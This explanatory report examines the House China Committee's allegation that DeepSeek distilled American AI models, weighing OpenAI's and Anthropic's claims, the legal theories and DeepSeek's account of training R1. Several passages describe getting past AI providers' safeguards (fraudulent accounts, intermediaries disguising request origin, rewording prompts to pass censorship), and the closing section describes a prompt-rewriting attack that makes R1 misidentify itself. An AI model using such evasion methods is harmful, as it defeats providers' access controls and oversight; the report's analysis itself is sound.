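# The House China Committee's "DeepSeek Unmasked" Report and Its Distillation Allegations

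## What is the "DeepSeek Unmasked" report, and what does it allege?

The House Select Committee on China (2025) published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report on the Chinese artificial intelligence company DeepSeek, on 16 April 2025. Its most consequential allegation is about distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. The committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had built its model by distilling American ones, in violation of the terms on which American companies sell access to them. It also alleged that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China, censors its chatbot's answers, and appears to run on Nvidia chips whose export to China the United States restricts.

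John Moolenaar of Michigan, the committee's Republican chairman, and Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, its senior Democrat at the time, released the report. In the subtitle, they call DeepSeek the Chinese Communist Party's "latest tool for spying, stealing, and subverting" US export controls. The report has about eleven pages of text, 43 endnotes and a chart of DeepSeek's ownership. Roughly one page covers distillation.

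The committee is a special panel that the House of Representatives set up in 2023 to investigate America's strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party. It cannot pass or amend bills. It can hold public hearings, subpoena testimony and documents, and recommend policy to the rest of the House (Hudiburg, 2025, *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)*). Its findings do not establish guilt or oblige any agency to act. It is also unclear how much of the committee supports the document. The House Select Committee on China's *Rules of the Select Committee* require a majority vote for a formal committee report, but the press releases for *DeepSeek Unmasked* name the two sponsors without mentioning a vote.

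### DeepSeek and the alarm over R1

DeepSeek is a Chinese company in Hangzhou founded by Liang Wenfeng, who also founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm. The House Select Committee on China found from Chinese corporate filings that a partnership in Ningbo holds 99% of DeepSeek and that Liang controls the partnership through a majority stake. High-Flyer supplied $420 million of early funding and shares with DeepSeek a computing cluster called Firefly, which has 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips.

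The committee calls DeepSeek's connections to Chinese state interests "significant". It cites the company's location in a state-subsidized innovation district, its ties with a strategic state laboratory, and Liang's studies under a scientist whose research has military applications. None of these associations is a government shareholding or evidence that the party directed how DeepSeek trained its models.

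On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long step-by-step "reasoning trace" before giving a final answer. DeepSeek (2025) described R1's performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1", the reasoning model OpenAI had introduced four months earlier. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and let anyone download the model. Quartz reported that DeepSeek had put the training cost of a model it released in December 2024 at $5.6 million.

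Investors reacted a week later. On 27 January Nvidia lost close to $600 billion in market value, which NBC DFW called the biggest drop ever for a US company. Meyer (2025) put the day's losses in US stocks at more than $1 trillion and thought the Trump administration had been as surprised as the investors. Days earlier, President Trump had announced a privately funded $500 billion program of AI infrastructure. He called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry, but Fortune (2025) reported that he also saw a cheaper way of building models as "a positive".

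Washington had its own reason to worry. Since October 2022, the US government had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China to slow this kind of progress. If a Chinese company could still come close to the best American models at a fraction of the price, it had found ways around the restrictions, needed far less computing power than American officials had assumed, or both. The committee's report opens by citing an unnamed American AI executive who put the US lead at about three months, while others in the industry had claimed 18 months. Distillation was another possible explanation for the low price, since American companies might have paid for part of the work.

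### How distillation works

To distill a teacher model into a student model, an engineer might send the teacher 1,000 maths problems and collect a written solution to each. For 17 × 24, the teacher might produce "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408". The engineer then throws out the solutions with wrong final answers and trains the student to reproduce the rest, one token at a time.

Suppose the student is given the problem and the solution up to "17 × 4 =". It assigns a probability to every possible next token, including 0.2 to "68". The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of this probability, −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. The training algorithm adjusts the student's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make "68" more likely. When the probability reaches 0.9, the error is about 0.1. After the algorithm has done this many times for every token of every solution,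 the student tends to split a multiplication into easier parts, even in problems that weren't in the training set.

The engineer in this example needs only the teacher model's text output, which any paying customer can collect, and not its weights. Allegations about distillation therefore concern accounts and terms of use rather than the kind of break-in that stealing weights would involve.

Besides writing examples, a teacher can grade the student's work. The student attempts the 1,000 problems itself, the teacher marks each attempt, and the engineer trains the student to produce more of what earned good marks. The teacher's judgment then shapes the student even if the student is never trained on text the teacher wrote. The engineer can also use the teacher to filter poor examples out of a collection of training data and rewrite the untidy ones.

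DeepSeek's engineers used their own models in all these ways. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes how an experimental forerunner of R1 generated reasoning traces. It also describes how DeepSeek-V3 marked answers correct or incorrect by comparing them with reference solutions, and tidied up the traces, for instance by translating those that mixed English and Chinese. A company wrongs nobody by doing this with its own models, but OpenAI complained to the committee that DeepSeek employees had extracted reasoning from OpenAI's models and used those models for grading and editing too.

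Distillation between companies can also be legitimate, as it was with R1. Guo and colleagues took six smaller models from the openly available Qwen and Llama families and trained them on about 800,000 samples generated with R1. One of these models, with 32 billion weights, scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition. For comparison, the team trained a Qwen model of the same size without distillation, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning (trial and error, with a reward for correct answers), and it scored 47.0%.

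Distillation is attractive because it can add a great deal of skill with little extra text. At the average sample length that Guo and colleagues give, 800,000 samples come to about 4.3 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3's first round of training used 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 3,000 times as many. Distillation does not replace that first round, since the student model has to start from a capable base model.

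DeepSeek released R1 under a license that expressly allows others to distill it, while OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to use its outputs to develop competing models. Whether the same training procedure is authorized therefore depends on whose model is being distilled. The committee's definition blurs this somewhat by describing distillation as the "systematic extraction and replication" of other models' reasoning capabilities, which makes the word itself sound like an accusation. Engineers use it for the technique, with or without permission.

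This also explains why a company might hide its model's reasoning traces from paying customers. A student model can learn a procedure from worked steps, but only a single answer from a result such as "408". Good worked steps are hard to find elsewhere because, as Guo and colleagues observe, solutions written by people often leave out the steps where the writer reflects and checks. OpenAI told the committee that reasoning outputs can help a competitor develop advanced reasoning faster and at lower cost. Hiding them also removes one way for honest customers to check how the model reached its answer.

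### The four findings

The committee did not claim the same degree of certainty for everything it alleged. Its executive summary lists four findings:

| Subject | Allegation | Stated certainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government classes as a Chinese military company | Stated as fact |
| Censorship | DeepSeek covertly alters its results to fit party propaganda, as Chinese law requires | Stated as fact |
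| Distillation | DeepSeek used "unlawful model distillation techniques" to create its model | "Highly likely" |
| Chips | DeepSeek's model runs on advanced Nvidia chips, including tens of thousands now restricted from export to China | "Appears to be" for the use of Nvidia chips; "reportedly" for the restricted ones |

The military-linked company in the report's data allegation is China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications operator. The committee relied on DeepSeek's privacy policy, which acknowledges that user data goes to China, and on the security firm Feroot, whose researchers found links to China Mobile in the code of DeepSeek's web login page. The committee conceded that the extent of the transmission "remains unconfirmed", which fits poorly with its conclusion that the app is a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering.

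The committee reported that DeepSeek's chatbot alters or suppresses its responses on politically sensitive topics in 85% of cases, citing a test by Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI models. Chinese regulations require AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values". The majority's press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), gave the figure as "more than 85% of DeepSeek's responses", without limiting it to politically sensitive topics.

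The executive summary also states the distillation finding more strongly than the body of the report does. In the body, the committee uses the section heading "potential unauthorized distillation" and writes that DeepSeek very probably violated American companies' terms of service. In the executive summary, it calls the same conduct "unlawful" and describes it as "stealing". Breaking a contract is different from breaking a criminal law, and for distillation the committee cites OpenAI's terms of use but no statute or court decision.

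The majority's press release stated without qualification that DeepSeek "was trained using material unlawfully obtained" from American models. The minority's release, the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), used the phrase "likely trained", which is closer to what the two sponsors had signed.

### What the committee relied on

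Much of the report relies on public material. The House Select Committee on China drew heavily on news coverage, including stories from Reuters, the *Wall Street Journal* and technology sites, and on studies by security companies and a think tank. It also cited Chinese laws and Nvidia's filings with the US securities regulator. The report's figure of at least 60,000 chips for DeepSeek is an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, which neither DeepSeek nor Nvidia had confirmed.

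Other material is not public. The endnotes on DeepSeek's ownership cite corporate filings "on file with the Select Committee", though a patient outsider could presumably find similar records in China. The public can check much less of the evidence for distillation. The committee based its judgment on meetings with American industry leaders, most of whom it does not name, and on a written statement from OpenAI. That section of the report has only two endnotes. One cites OpenAI's published terms of use, and the other cites the OpenAI statement, which is also "on file", so readers can see only the paragraph the committee quoted. The committee could take sworn testimony and subpoena records, but it cites neither for this finding, and it describes no technical test of its own on DeepSeek's model.

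## What evidence did the committee and OpenAI give for distillation?

Since the committee ran no test of its own, it depended on what American AI companies told it, and OpenAI is the only one it quotes. Its section on distillation makes these claims, in this order:

| What the committee wrote | Support it gave |
| --- | --- |
| Allegations of distillation arose in the "leadup" to R1's release | None |
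| DeepSeek "highly likely" distilled US models to create an imitation, in breach of terms of service | Meetings with unnamed industry leaders |
| DeepSeek staff entered US models under aliases and bought dozens of accounts through international banking channels | None, though stated as fact |
| Industry leaders had "high confidence" that this occurred | No names, no endnote |
| DeepSeek employees extracted reasoning from OpenAI's models and used them for grading and editing | One paragraph of a letter from OpenAI |
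| OpenAI forbids using its outputs to build competing models | OpenAI's published terms of use |
| DeepSeek was the first company to deploy a model replicating OpenAI's o-series (o1 and its successors) | OpenAI's word, no endnote |

The sentence about aliases and purchased accounts makes the most serious accusation in the section but cites no source. The committee wrote that DeepSeek personnel "infiltrated" American models and "fraudulently evaded protective measures", without qualifying either claim with "likely". Perhaps it heard this in the same private meetings. A year later, a witness from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, gave the committee a smaller estimate. In *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) supposed that DeepSeek's researchers had used "a few accounts" to create a few thousand samples, and cited only DeepSeek's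 paper on R1. Outsiders can't check either number.

The industry leaders expressed "high confidence", while the committee's own judgment is "highly likely". American intelligence agencies use "high confidence" for judgments that rest on good sources. The committee doesn't explain what the industry leaders meant by the phrase, how many of them there were, or whether they had seen DeepSeek's traffic on their own systems or only heard about it from OpenAI. Being first to match the o-series is evidence that DeepSeek worked quickly, which a company can do by copying or through good research.

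### OpenAI's letter of 2025

OpenAI's paragraph is the best evidence in the section and contains four separate claims. DeepSeek disputes the distillation charge, so it matters what each claim would prove.

OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees "circumvented guardrails" to extract reasoning outputs from its models. If so, DeepSeek had text it could use to train a student model. But OpenAI did not write that DeepSeek had trained on this text, only that such outputs "can be used" for distillation. To show that DeepSeek trained on it, an investigator would need the records linking the accounts to DeepSeek employees, the dates and number of requests, and the models' responses. The investigator would then have to look for those responses in R1's training data, which DeepSeek has not published.

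The phrase "reasoning outputs" is also unclear. It could mean the reasoning traces that OpenAI hid from its customers, or ordinary worked solutions that any chatbot writes on request. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, saw no evidence that distillers were obtaining full nonpublic traces from American models.

The claim about R1's style is easier to examine, at least on R1's side, because anyone can download the model and read its reasoning. OpenAI reported "reasoning structures and phrase patterns" that align with the behavior of its own models. Distillation would produce such a resemblance, but training on ordinary web pages might too, since by 2024 people had posted a great deal of ChatGPT's writing online and developers train base models largely on web text. To establish that the resemblance is unusual, OpenAI would have to show the matching samples and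 how closely R1 resembles models whose makers never collected OpenAI's outputs.

OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had used its models to grade responses and to filter and transform training data. This was its most direct claim about how a DeepSeek model was made. If it is true, OpenAI's models helped shape that model. OpenAI did not name the model but could probably identify it from its logs. A grading request contains the answer to be graded, so OpenAI could compare those answers with the output of R1 and its predecessors. The committee published no samples of those answers.

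The number and purpose of the requests would also matter, because some grading is innocent. In their paper on R1, Guo and colleagues report using GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to judge two public tests of chat quality, as the tests' designers prescribe. This measured a finished model. Sending hundreds of thousands of draft answers to be graded, and training on the grades, would go beyond evaluation.

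OpenAI also claims that DeepSeek "likely" used leading open-source models to create synthetic data, which is training data written by a model. This would not break OpenAI's rules, and the developers of many open models allow it. The claim also weakens the argument from style, because if an open model's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, DeepSeek could have picked up ChatGPT's phrasing from that model without sending OpenAI any requests.

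### From "may have" to "we know"

OpenAI's statements grew firmer over a year. On 28 January 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but gave no details. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) quoted OpenAI's more careful response that it was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models". OpenAI also told the *Financial Times* that it had found evidence of distillation, but Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI claims DeepSeek used its model to train cheaper alternative* noted that OpenAI had provided no proof.

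All this came at least eight days after R1's release, so the committee's "leadup" seems to be wrong for the best-known allegations. One partial exception is a TechCrunch article of 27 December 2024, cited by Mahmood, about DeepSeek-V3, the model behind R1, identifying itself as ChatGPT. The committee may also have confused the date of the accusations with the date of the conduct. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, Microsoft's security researchers noticed in the autumn of 2024 that people they believed "may be linked to DeepSeek" were taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, which software developers pay to use. Windows Central's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of using data without permission* adds that OpenAI and Microsoft found accounts they believed were DeepSeek's, and that those accounts lost access that year on suspicion of distillation.

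This timing helps OpenAI's case, because data collected in the autumn could have gone into a model released in January. Still, the link to DeepSeek and the use of the data were suspicions at that point. OpenAI wrote "may have" in January and "we found" in its letter to the committee, and the public has learned little about how it moved from the first claim to the second.

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the committee another letter. This time it released the text, according to *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD. Seetharaman and Arámburo, reporting for Reuters, quote OpenAI as having "observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" that were developing ways around its access restrictions, including intermediaries that disguise where a request comes from. OpenAI also wrote, "We also know that DeepSeek employees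 developed code" to obtain outputs "for distillation". OpenAI went further here than in its 2025 letter by stating a purpose. It also widened the alleged targets to "U.S. AI models" in general and, in a passage that Mahmood quotes, extended the accusation to several other major Chinese developers and some university laboratories.

But the new letter was mostly about newer conduct. Its subject was DeepSeek's efforts to train the successor to R1, according to a Bloomberg story carried by the Taipei Times. OpenAI gave no count of accounts or requests in the passages that the two news agencies quoted.

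Politicians and their witnesses grew more certain about distillation faster than the evidence for it improved. The April 2025 press releases from the majority and minority of the House Select Committee on China both mention distillation in the second paragraph, the majority's as a fact and the minority's as likely, but neither lists it among the key findings. In the majority's release, Moolenaar said "we now know" DeepSeek had exploited American models. By February 2026 he was saying that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". In April 2026 Mahmood testified that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack to create R1, and quoted the committee's "highly likely" finding as being about R1 and OpenAI, though that sentence names neither. Mahmood also wrote that "independent reporting" had corroborated the finding. Judging by their headlines, the two articles cited for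 this are about OpenAI's investigation and Sacks's remarks, so the corroboration appears to come from the same accusers.

### Anthropic's account

Support from a second company arrived on 23 February 2026. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the developer of the Claude models accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed them as follows:

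| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Share of the 16 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | About 81% |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | About 21% |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 1% |

(The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because Anthropic rounded its figures.)

Anthropic was more specific than OpenAI had been. It attributed each campaign "with high confidence" from network addresses, technical data attached to the requests, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. They used Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, grade answers against a list of criteria, and reword politically sensitive questions so that they would pass censorship. OpenAI had described the same grading practice ten months earlier. Because the two companies had separate logs,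 Anthropic's report makes OpenAI's claim more believable.

Outsiders still have to rely on Anthropic's account. The company wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available", but it published a description of the evidence and released no logs. Anthropic says the one prompt it printed approximates those it saw.

Anthropic's account doesn't show how DeepSeek trained R1. Anthropic gave no dates for the DeepSeek traffic and did not say which model, if any, DeepSeek had trained on it. R1 came out in January 2025, so data DeepSeek collected later can't have influenced that version. Even traffic from 2024 would concern Claude, whereas the committee's evidence concerned OpenAI's models. A company that distills one competitor's models in 2026 is more likely to have distilled another's in 2024, but this is weak evidence that DeepSeek used OpenAI's models to train R1, and it doesn't indicate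 how much R1 owed to them.

DeepSeek's share, 150,000 exchanges, is hard to interpret. If each exchange had produced one training example, the number of examples would be less than a fifth of the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used to distill R1 into smaller models. Sokhansanj takes the low figure as a sign that DeepSeek may have done little more than other AI companies do, and points out that its models are still among China's most powerful. But distillation can work with fairly few examples, and Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected.

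### Was it "unlawful"?

The only rule the committee cites is in OpenAI's terms of use. Customers may not "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI", extract data automatically, or use the service to learn about the underlying models. The committee quotes the version of 11 December 2024, but Microsoft noticed the suspicious traffic earlier, in the autumn, so a court would have to check which terms applied then.

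Breaking these terms would be a breach of contract, but OpenAI might not win even that case. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) found that AI companies had suspended accounts over such terms, but that none had sued for damages or an injunction. Most American courts would hold that a customer who signs up has agreed to the terms, but it is less certain what a company may demand in them. OpenAI is generally free to refuse to serve a competitor, but judges are more suspicious when a company requires customers not to compete with it as a condition of service.

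Federal copyright law could also defeat the claim, because it overrides state-law claims, including some contract claims, that are equivalent to copyright claims. Henderson and Lemley discuss a lawsuit by Genius, a website whose users transcribe song lyrics, which accused Google of copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, so it sued over its terms of use, and the federal appeals court in New York rejected the claim as equivalent to a copyright claim. OpenAI would have a similar problem if it doesn't own what its models write. Many other courts follow a 1996 decision under which copyright law almost never overrides a contract, so the outcome might depend on where OpenAI sued.

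OpenAI probably doesn't own its models' outputs. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that OpenAI's terms assign them to the customer. American copyright also requires a human author, and the US Copyright Office reaffirmed in January 2025 that prompting a model generally doesn't meet that requirement on its own. According to Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, the office also rejected the argument that the law should change to counter foreign companies that distill American models.

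Trade-secret law is more contested. A trade secret has to be secret, and OpenAI gives its outputs to anyone with an account. The law also expressly allows people to take a product apart to learn how it works. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* sets out the opposing theory, that the secret is everything the model has learned, which the owner never hands over and lets customers use only through controlled access. Sokhansanj considers a case about life insurance quotes the nearest precedent. In that case, an appeals court let a trade-secret claim proceed against a company that had copied so many quotes from a public website that it had in effect taken the database behind them. But the case involved a proprietary database and allegedly copied code, and Sokhansanj thinks a claim over distillation is very unlikely to succeed.

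The law against computer misuse may fit best, depending on how DeepSeek gained access. Since the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, breaking a website's terms alone has generally not counted as exceeding authorized access. Sokhansanj argues that evading a block is different. If OpenAI shut DeepSeek's accounts in 2024 and the same people came back under false names, they might have committed a crime. The committee's claim of "unlawful" conduct therefore depends heavily on its statement about aliases and purchased accounts, for which it gave no source.

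Courts have settled little of this. Patently-O's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025) describes a suit in which a medical AI company accused a competitor of extracting secrets from its model through prompts, and sued under contract, trade-secret, computer-misuse and copyright-protection law. Sokhansanj reports that a recent suit of this kind, presumably the same one, settled before a judge reached the merits. In autumn 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had trained a legal research tool on material from its rival Westlaw. OpenAI alleges something similar, but the Westlaw summaries were human-written and copyrighted. The judges also stressed that theirs was not a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported.

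A month after the committee published its report, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, testified that Congress should create "new statutory tools to criminalize intentional distillation that violates terms of service". His request suggests that such distillation was not already clearly a crime. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which quotes his testimony, favors sanctions partly because it is uncertain how existing criminal law applies to distillation.

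### The accusers' own interests

OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial reason to want the US government to act against DeepSeek, because they charge for access to their best models while DeepSeek gives its models away or sells access cheaply. A loss for these companies is not necessarily a loss for the public. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026), a theoretical study of competition between an established developer and a distiller, finds that users can gain from distillation because it raises the quality of the models on the market.

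A motive to accuse DeepSeek doesn't make the accusation false. The companies that run the models are best placed to notice distillation, so a true complaint would also come from them. But the motive is a good reason to want someone else to see the logs. An independent examiner could read them under a confidentiality agreement, and the committee could have subpoenaed the logs.

Critics also accuse the companies of hypocrisy. Henderson and Lemley write that AI companies trained their models on content scraped from others and now "want to prevent the same thing from happening to them". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Anthropic paid about $1.5 billion to settle a suit over pirated books, although the judge had called the training itself "exceedingly" transformative and so a candidate for fair use. American companies seem to distill one another's models too. Sokhansanj reports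 that Elon Musk acknowledged in court in 2026 that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and testified that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies".

Anthropic replies that distillation is a legitimate method and that its complaint is about fraudulent accounts, use from a country where it doesn't offer Claude, and copies that lack the original's safeguards. Just Security adds that authors can sue American AI companies in American courts, and that the US government has its own security interest in the matter, however the companies got their training data. This answer is fair where a company can show fraud, but much weaker against a customer who used a real name, paid the bill and broke the clause about competing models, a breach that is apparently common in the industry.

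## How does DeepSeek answer, and what do tests of its models show?

DeepSeek denies that R1 learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but it has not answered everything OpenAI alleges. Its researchers made the denial to referees for the journal *Nature*, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. *Nature* published a revised, peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1* on 17 September 2025, along with documents from the review. The denial was not a reply to the committee, and it is unclear whether DeepSeek ever sent one. Later that year, the company did not respond to questions for Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*.

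### What DeepSeek says about the base model

Guo and colleagues write in an appendix to the revised paper that they trained the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, "exclusively" on plain web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data. They concede that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the base model may have learned indirectly. They also deny intentionally including synthetic data from OpenAI in the "cooldown", the last part of a base model's training, for which developers usually save their best material.

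The team gives July 2024 as the base model's knowledge cutoff, and OpenAI first released o1 that September. If the cutoff is right, the OpenAI-written pages came from older models such as GPT-4, and the base model could not have learned o1's style of reasoning from the web. It could still have learned something about solving problems from those pages, because the older models also write out worked solutions.

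DeepSeek's account of its data isn't entirely consistent. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of a 2025 index of how transparent AI developers are, quotes a separate disclosure in which DeepSeek says it also licenses proprietary datasets from other companies. These datasets may be the e-books, or DeepSeek may have used them for other models.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

R1-Zero, R1's experimental forerunner, is DeepSeek's best evidence against the charge of copying. DeepSeek trained it from the base model by reinforcement learning, without showing it any worked examples. The model wrote 16 solutions to each question. A program rewarded a solution if its final answer matched the reference answer or, for code, if it passed a set of tests. The program also gave an equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers.

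The training algorithm then compared each solution with the other 15. Its measure of how much better or worse solution *i* did is called the advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, and ignore the reward for format. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct solution gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm makes the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every solution gets the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question.

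This procedure uses no teacher model, only questions and a way to check the answers. The team says its maths questions came from competitions held before 2023. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent in its output, while "wait" was nearly absent early on and became common only after step 8,000. If DeepSeek had first trained the model on traces like o1's, one would expect many of these words from the beginning.

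So a model can get much better at reasoning without copying another model's traces. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the paper, told Scientific American that he couldn't be 100% sure R1 wasn't trained on OpenAI's examples, but that other labs' attempts to replicate the method suggested to him that DeepSeek hadn't needed them. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication".

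R1-Zero's results don't show how much its base model owed to OpenAI. Subbarao Kambhampati, another referee, explained to Science News that this kind of training works only if the model already guesses correctly some of the time. A base model that had read many OpenAI-written solutions might guess better. To address this, Guo and colleagues repeated the training on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that the Chinese company Alibaba released a month before o1. The retrained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own tuned version. This is good evidence that the method works on a model that has never seen o1's output. But it doesn't rule out help from GPT-4's answers, which could also have been in Alibaba's data, and the score was far below R1-Zero's 77.9%.

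R1-Zero's answers were also unpleasant to read because they mixed English and Chinese and often gave only the final result. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and first trained it on a few thousand "cold-start" examples. According to the revised paper, R1-Zero generated the reasoning, the team kept the traces with correct answers, and human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style. An LLM then rewrote more in the same style, people checked the results, and DeepSeek-V3 tidied the text. The team doesn't name the LLM that did the rewriting, though it may well have been DeepSeek-V3.

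The January 2025 version of the paper was vaguer. In the passage that Stanford CRFM quotes, the team listed several ways of collecting these examples, including "directly prompting models to generate detailed answers with reflection and verification", but did not name the models. A suspicious reader could have taken them to include o1.

After the cold start came a round of reinforcement learning, then training on about 800,000 examples, then more reinforcement learning. The team tested the model at each stage:

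| Stage | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 (maths) | ArenaHard (chat quality) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 53.6 |
| R1, stage 1 | Cold-start examples | 59.0% | 77.0 |
| R1, stage 2 | Reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 73.2 |
| R1, stage 3 | 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 75.6 |
| R1, final | More reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 92.3 |

The final R1 scores less than two points higher on this maths contest than R1-Zero, which had no examples to copy. Even if the cold-start traces came from OpenAI, R1 would not have needed them for its maths score. The added stages mattered much more for chat quality. The largest gain there came with the cold-start examples, and the second largest came in the last stage, when DeepSeek began to reward answers that a grading model preferred. If OpenAI's models helped with grading, their help would probably have mattered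 most in that last stage.

The team puts the computing cost of this work at $294,000, on top of the cost of the base model. Only about $10,000 of that went on creating the training examples. These are DeepSeek's own figures and leave out salaries, but they suggest that copied traces could not explain much of the low price, since most of the computing cost was in the base model.

### How the denial matches OpenAI's claims

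OpenAI made four claims in its 2025 letter to the committee, and DeepSeek's account answers some of them better than others:

| OpenAI's claim | DeepSeek's account | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees got around safeguards to extract reasoning | R1 did not learn by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples | Whether employees collected such examples, and what for |
| R1's reasoning resembles that of OpenAI's models | The base model read OpenAI-written web pages, and DeepSeek designed R1's conversational style | How close the resemblance is |
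| Employees used OpenAI's models to grade answers and to filter and transform data | DeepSeek-V3 judged the preference pairs and tidied the traces | Who labeled the safety data, and which model rewrote the cold-start examples |
| DeepSeek likely used open-source models to create synthetic data | The base model had no added synthetic data, and DeepSeek names only its own models as sources of later data | The same unnamed model, and the origin of DeepSeek-V3's tuning data |

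The first claim and DeepSeek's denial could both be true. An employee might have extracted reasoning from o1 to study it, or to train a model that DeepSeek never released. OpenAI's claim is about what people did with their accounts, which the paper doesn't discuss, and DeepSeek's statement to the referees is about what R1 learned from.

Guo and colleagues offer an explanation for R1's style that doesn't involve OpenAI. They write that its vivid way of reasoning mostly reflects choices by DeepSeek's engineers, who thought users would prefer a first-person voice. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". This explanation is plausible, but it also means that R1's phrasing came in through the cold-start examples, which the public can't inspect in full.

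DeepSeek answers the claim about grading least directly. The paper describes how DeepSeek-V3 compared pairs of answers to general questions, judging each pair four times with the order shuffled. The team averaged the scores, kept only pairs with a clear winner, and used 66,000 of them to train the grading model that shaped R1's chat answers. If this account is complete, OpenAI's models had no part in that step. But the team also trained a safety grader on 106,000 prompts with answers marked "safe" or "unsafe", and doesn't say who or what marked them.

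OpenAI's models could also have influenced R1 through DeepSeek-V3. About 200,000 of R1's 800,000 examples cover subjects such as writing and translation, and for these the team reused parts of the data it had used to tune DeepSeek-V3. The R1 paper doesn't trace where that data came from. If OpenAI's models had written or filtered some of it, they would have influenced R1, but DeepSeek could still truthfully say that R1 hadn't copied OpenAI's *reasoning* examples.

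Besides the two tests of chat quality, DeepSeek used OpenAI's GPT-4o in safety tests for the revised paper. It had GPT-4o judge whether the answers of several finished models were safe, which is evaluation rather than training. One of these tests put 9,330 questions in 50 languages to at least four models, producing more than 37,000 answers to grade. A large number of grading requests is therefore not enough to show that DeepSeek was training on the grades.

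### The missing training data

DeepSeek could settle much of this by publishing its data. The revised paper announces the release of the tuning and reinforcement-learning data but has "xxx" in place of the link. The team says it uploaded the data as an attachment for the review, so the referees may have seen some of it. Scientific American reported that DeepSeek had not published its training data with the paper.

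Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek zero on each of the index's first ten questions. These cover how the company acquires data, which public datasets it uses, how its web crawler works, whether it trains on its users' conversations, what it licenses, and who writes or labels new data for it. DeepSeek earned the points for naming the sources and purpose of its synthetic data, partly because the *Nature* paper explains which models helped generate it. But the assessors found that DeepSeek had not fully disclosed how it acquired the data for turning V3 into R1, which is the part of the training that OpenAI's claims are mostly about.

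### Asking R1 who made it

Outsiders can also test R1 without DeepSeek's cooperation. In an early attempt, *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a program that repeatedly rewrites prompts until a model misidentifies itself. One prompt told a story about a brilliant AI named John and then asked whether any open-source contributors had helped develop it. R1 replied that it was not John but "an AI developed by OpenAI".

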